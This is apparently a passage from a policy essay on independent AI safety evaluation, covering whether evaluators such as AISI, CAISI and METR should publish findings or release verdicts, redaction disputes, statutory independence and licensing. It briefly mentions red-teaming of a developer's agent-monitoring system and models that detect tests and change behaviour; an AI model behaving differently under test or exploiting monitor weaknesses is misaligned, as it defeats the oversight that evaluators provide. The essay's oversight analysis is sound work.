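Secrecy about details, such as a working exploit, is easier to defend than secrecy about a recommendation against release. The recommendation contains no instructions for misuse, though a foreign intelligence service might learn from it which model was worth stealing. Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing the information by audience. The developer and the body that supervises evaluators would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The same arrangement could work for a state evaluator and would leave little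 reason to withhold everything.

The most persuasive argument for neutrality is that nobody elected AISI's researchers to weigh the risk of an attack against the benefits of a release. Kalkar and colleagues call findings "evidence, not verdicts", and would leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do about them. That division of labour is sensible when a public authority decides whether to release a model. In Britain, however, the developer's executives decide, and they are unelected too. When AISI says nothing, the value judgement stays with the developer instead of passing to Parliament.

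Elected politicians could make the judgement in advance by setting a danger threshold, so that the evaluator would only report whether a model had crossed it. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Politicians could choose lower numbers, but evaluators would still have to forecast how many people an attack would kill and whether it was imminent, because a test score does not measure either.

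### Arguments for public verdicts

The public would suffer the harm from a bad release, whoever had paid for the tests. That is a better reason for openness than the argument that taxpayers should hear what the testers think because they fund AISI and CAISI. Paying for research entitles the public to an account of the work, but full findings would provide that without a verdict. The taxpayer argument would also no longer apply if someone else paid. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to finance private evaluations through a compulsory pooled fund, much as drug companies' fees help to finance reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

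An evaluator's silence can also look like approval. If officials have had a model for weeks and raised no objection, a developer may reasonably think they have none, as the dispute over the launch of Fable 5 showed. AISI has often said that its tests are not safety certificates, but customers are more likely to see the developer's mention of a test than AISI's disclaimer. A public verdict would remove the ambiguity. A simpler remedy would be for access agreements to require developers to print a standard sentence saying that the evaluator has tested the model but has not judged its release.

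Developers can quote selectively from test results that have not been published. Anthropic summed up CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards in one favourable sentence, and OpenAI left an unflattering comparison out of its launch-day account of AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra. An official verdict would be harder to misrepresent, although a developer could still quote "safe enough" and omit the conditions. Publishing the findings in full on launch day would address the problem more directly, without requiring the evaluator to give an opinion.

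The case for speaking out is much stronger when the evaluator knows of a danger that nobody else outside the company knows about. Suppose AISI discovered, three weeks before launch, that Larch could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and the developer intended to release it anyway. AISI would tell ministers, who have no clear power to stop the release. If they failed to persuade the company, a public warning would be almost the only option left. OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October that they would act on serious warnings, but that promise is least useful when a company disputes the evidence.

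Some public warnings would be wrong, and perhaps most. In an invented example, one model in 50 is too dangerous to release, and an evaluator correctly judges 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 90 per cent of the rest. Of 500 models, ten would be too dangerous, and the evaluator would warn about nine of them. It would also warn about 49 of the other 490, so only nine of its 58 warnings would be right. Any evaluator looking for a rare danger has this difficulty.

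Preventing one catastrophe may justify briefly delaying several harmless products. But after enough false alarms, developers and journalists would stop listening. Evaluators should therefore reserve public warnings for severe harms with strong evidence, and publish as much of that evidence as security allows.

Unpublished advice has a different fault: nobody can check it. If a minister ignores AISI's private advice, the public can't demand reasons or hold anyone responsible. It also can't find out whether the advice was poor and the minister was right to ignore it.

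Officials may write more frankly when they don't expect publication, but that is a stronger reason to delay publishing their advice than to keep it secret permanently. A parliamentary committee could read the advice in private at the time, and the government could publish it some months after the launch. Leaving the choice to ministers is less satisfactory, since they can publish the advice that suits them, as Andy Burnham did with AISI's letter in November.

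### What private evaluators can publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators working inside the company could publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Besides finished models, such "embedded" evaluators can study a developer's internal systems, documents and staff, which AISI and CAISI mostly can't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial, in March. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

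Access on this scale gives developers more reason to fear leaks. Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

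Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Many industries use such clauses, but they cause more trouble in AI because the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, may be what a reader needs to judge the risk.

Ten days after the date that Reuters' sources gave, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, with different publication terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details:

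| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR's six staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. They can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not share everything, because some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would therefore see that information and publish their evidence and "reasoned conclusions".

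Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would have no veto over the evaluators' reports. METR's experience in November suggests that a company with a right to redact can still remove a great deal. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

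Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that explaining what was driving the acceleration would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable safety argument as well as a commercial one. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers gain most from seeing evidence of that kind. The assessment began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, so it does not show whether Anthropic has kept Amodei's promise.

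METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing and that Anthropic removed it. They know less about CAISI, because NIST summarised its access agreements without saying whether a developer could object to publication.

Access can also be incomplete in ways that a contract doesn't show. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last, after they pointed out gaps. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

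The developers also choose their evaluators. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and opinions about risk. They use "neutrality" to mean having no preferred result. An evaluator could be neutral or biased in this sense whether or not it gives release verdicts.

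### Statutory independence and compulsory access

In 2024, AISI's leaders called a statute critical to its independence, and Brando Benifei has asked for "operational independence" for the EU AI Office. An act of Parliament could define AISI's purpose, give its director a fixed term and forbid ministers to alter its findings. Kalkar and colleagues suggest going further with the body that would supervise private evaluators. They argue that it might be wise to protect that body from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps, and that it need not belong to the government.

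Ministers could object that they would have to answer to Parliament for a body they did not control. A purpose written into law could also be out of date within a year or two in this field. Neither objection is decisive, because Parliament could question the director directly and define the purpose broadly. Ministers could still cut the budget, which is a more serious limitation. A statute without a right of access would also leave AISI as dependent on developers as it is now.

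Ed Newton-Rex, the campaigner whom TNW quoted after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, wants governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. A law of this kind could oblige developers above a certain size to submit each model several weeks before launch and fine them if they didn't. There would be disputes about what they had to hand over. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for private evaluators that a state body could copy:

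1. The evaluator writes a plan that states its question, its methods and the information it needs.
2. A company that objects proposes another way to provide the evidence.
3. If they can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

The main objection to compulsion in Britain is that American developers can launch elsewhere first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Compulsion could also worsen cooperation in some respects, because a company that now lets its engineers talk informally to AISI might send only what the law required. The evaluator would need enough staff to keep up with launches.

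Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should depend less on seeing models before release. They want it to help build a British market for AI testing, partly by setting requirements for firms that test systems used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met them. They also think AISI could be an honest broker in technical disputes, because neither AI superpower controls it. This work would be useful, but Parliament would still not learn from it whether a forthcoming model was dangerous.

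### Deadlines, refusals and the right to publish

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. METR has also called for timely publication. Both proposals concern private evaluators, but a legislature could give a state body a similar deadline, such as 30 days after launch. A 30-day deadline would have prevented the 89-day wait for AISI's Zero Energy results on GPT-6 Astra, if AISI had finished the tests in time.

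Deadlines can encourage hurried work, and an evaluator might avoid long, difficult tests if it risked missing the date. A fairer rule would count the deadline from the launch or the end of the test, whichever came later. The rule would need an exception for flaws the developer had not yet repaired. Someone other than the evaluator and the developer should approve each exception, or the exceptions could soon cover most of the important results.

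A duty to announce when developers refuse access would add almost no work. METR wants private evaluators to be open about the limits on their access. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators report what they couldn't assess for lack of information, so that a company could not improve its result by withholding evidence. AISI could apply the idea to whole models by publishing a short notice after each major launch saying whether it had been able to assess the model, which would need no new power over developers.

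A developer might complain that such a notice would embarrass it for following a lawful request from its own government, but the notice could include the company's explanation. Publishing it would probably strain AISI's relationships somewhat. But if a company would stop cooperating because AISI had truthfully reported a refusal, its cooperation was not very secure to begin with.

In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for broad access, control of their own findings and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions for their work. In a government body, evaluators would need the right to publish over the objections of ministers as well as developers. Officials could check a report for dangerous details and state secrets but could not delay it for being embarrassing.

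The objection to this right is that evaluators make mistakes, and a mistaken finding could cost a company billions of dollars, especially one about to sell shares. Giving the developer a short time to reply would reduce the risk. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending technical disputes to a panel of other evaluators and keeping any unresolved disagreement visible in the record. As METR's November report shows, the law would also have to define permitted redactions narrowly, or a company without a veto over a report could still remove most of the evidence.

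### A separate licensing body

A government that wants binding decisions on releases can assign them to a separate body from the one that runs the tests. The evaluator would report its findings to this licensing body, which would hear the developer, weigh the benefits and publish a decision with reasons. This would keep scientists out of the political judgement without leaving it to the company. The American AI Security Act comes close to a licensing scheme, but it would make the NSA responsible for both the review and the recommendations.

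Most other American measures would approve or license private evaluators, or require audits of developers, rather than license individual models. Kalkar and colleagues list these among the laws and proposals as of October 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Pilot with up to five approved evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
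| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | State approval of evaluators, which developers need not use |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by evaluators that CAISI licenses |
| FRONTIER AI Act | In Congress since July 2026 | Assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department |

Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER AI Act, argued that oversight belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). This is a good argument against oversight by the NSA, but civilian control is not enough to ensure openness. CAISI is already in a civilian department, and it has published little about American models since 2024.

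An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supported the act by comparing AI with other industries. Boeing alone does not decide whether a faulty aircraft is ready to fly, drug companies do not have the final say on their clinical trials, and public companies do not approve their own accounts. These comparisons show that outside checks are normal for dangerous or important products, but they offer less guidance on how to run those checks.

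Drug regulation is the most appealing precedent because the FDA examines evidence and can refuse approval, but general AI models are harder to assess. Rost counts more than 1,250 AI medical devices that the agency had authorised by early 2025, but most perform a narrow task that its reviewers can still assess, and none used generative AI. A general model has millions of uses, and its developer may replace it within months. Unlike drugs, recent models can also detect a test and change their behaviour, as Rost points out.

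Financial checks can serve as a model for AI evaluation, but some have failed. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating, so risky mortgage debt received top ratings. Evaluators could have the same incentive to please AI developers that choose and pay them. Pooling the funding and assigning evaluators independently would reduce that incentive. But even honest evaluators need reliable methods, and Kalkar and colleagues find that AI evaluation still lacks many of them.

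Charnock and colleagues instead use on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and food production as a comparison. This is closer to embedded evaluation, because the inspector sees how the organisation works as well as what it sells. The comparison fails on authority because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while the laws they cite for American banks and nuclear plants give inspectors a right of entry.

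Opponents of licensing worry about arbitrary power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the White House was already creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" through its voluntary framework for testing models. Officials had told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework. Some worried that firms that had not been briefed would know too little to take part. A coalition of more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

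It is reasonable to keep test questions private, but it is much harder to justify hiding who reviews a model, how long the review takes and what happens afterwards. As TNW observed, the government is deciding who gets access to advanced models whether or not it publishes its criteria. A licensing law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal could therefore protect companies more than the present voluntary system does, though it would also restrict them more.

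Licensing at release would still miss dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally. To address these, Charnock and colleagues propose continuous embedded assessments. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns first to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government.
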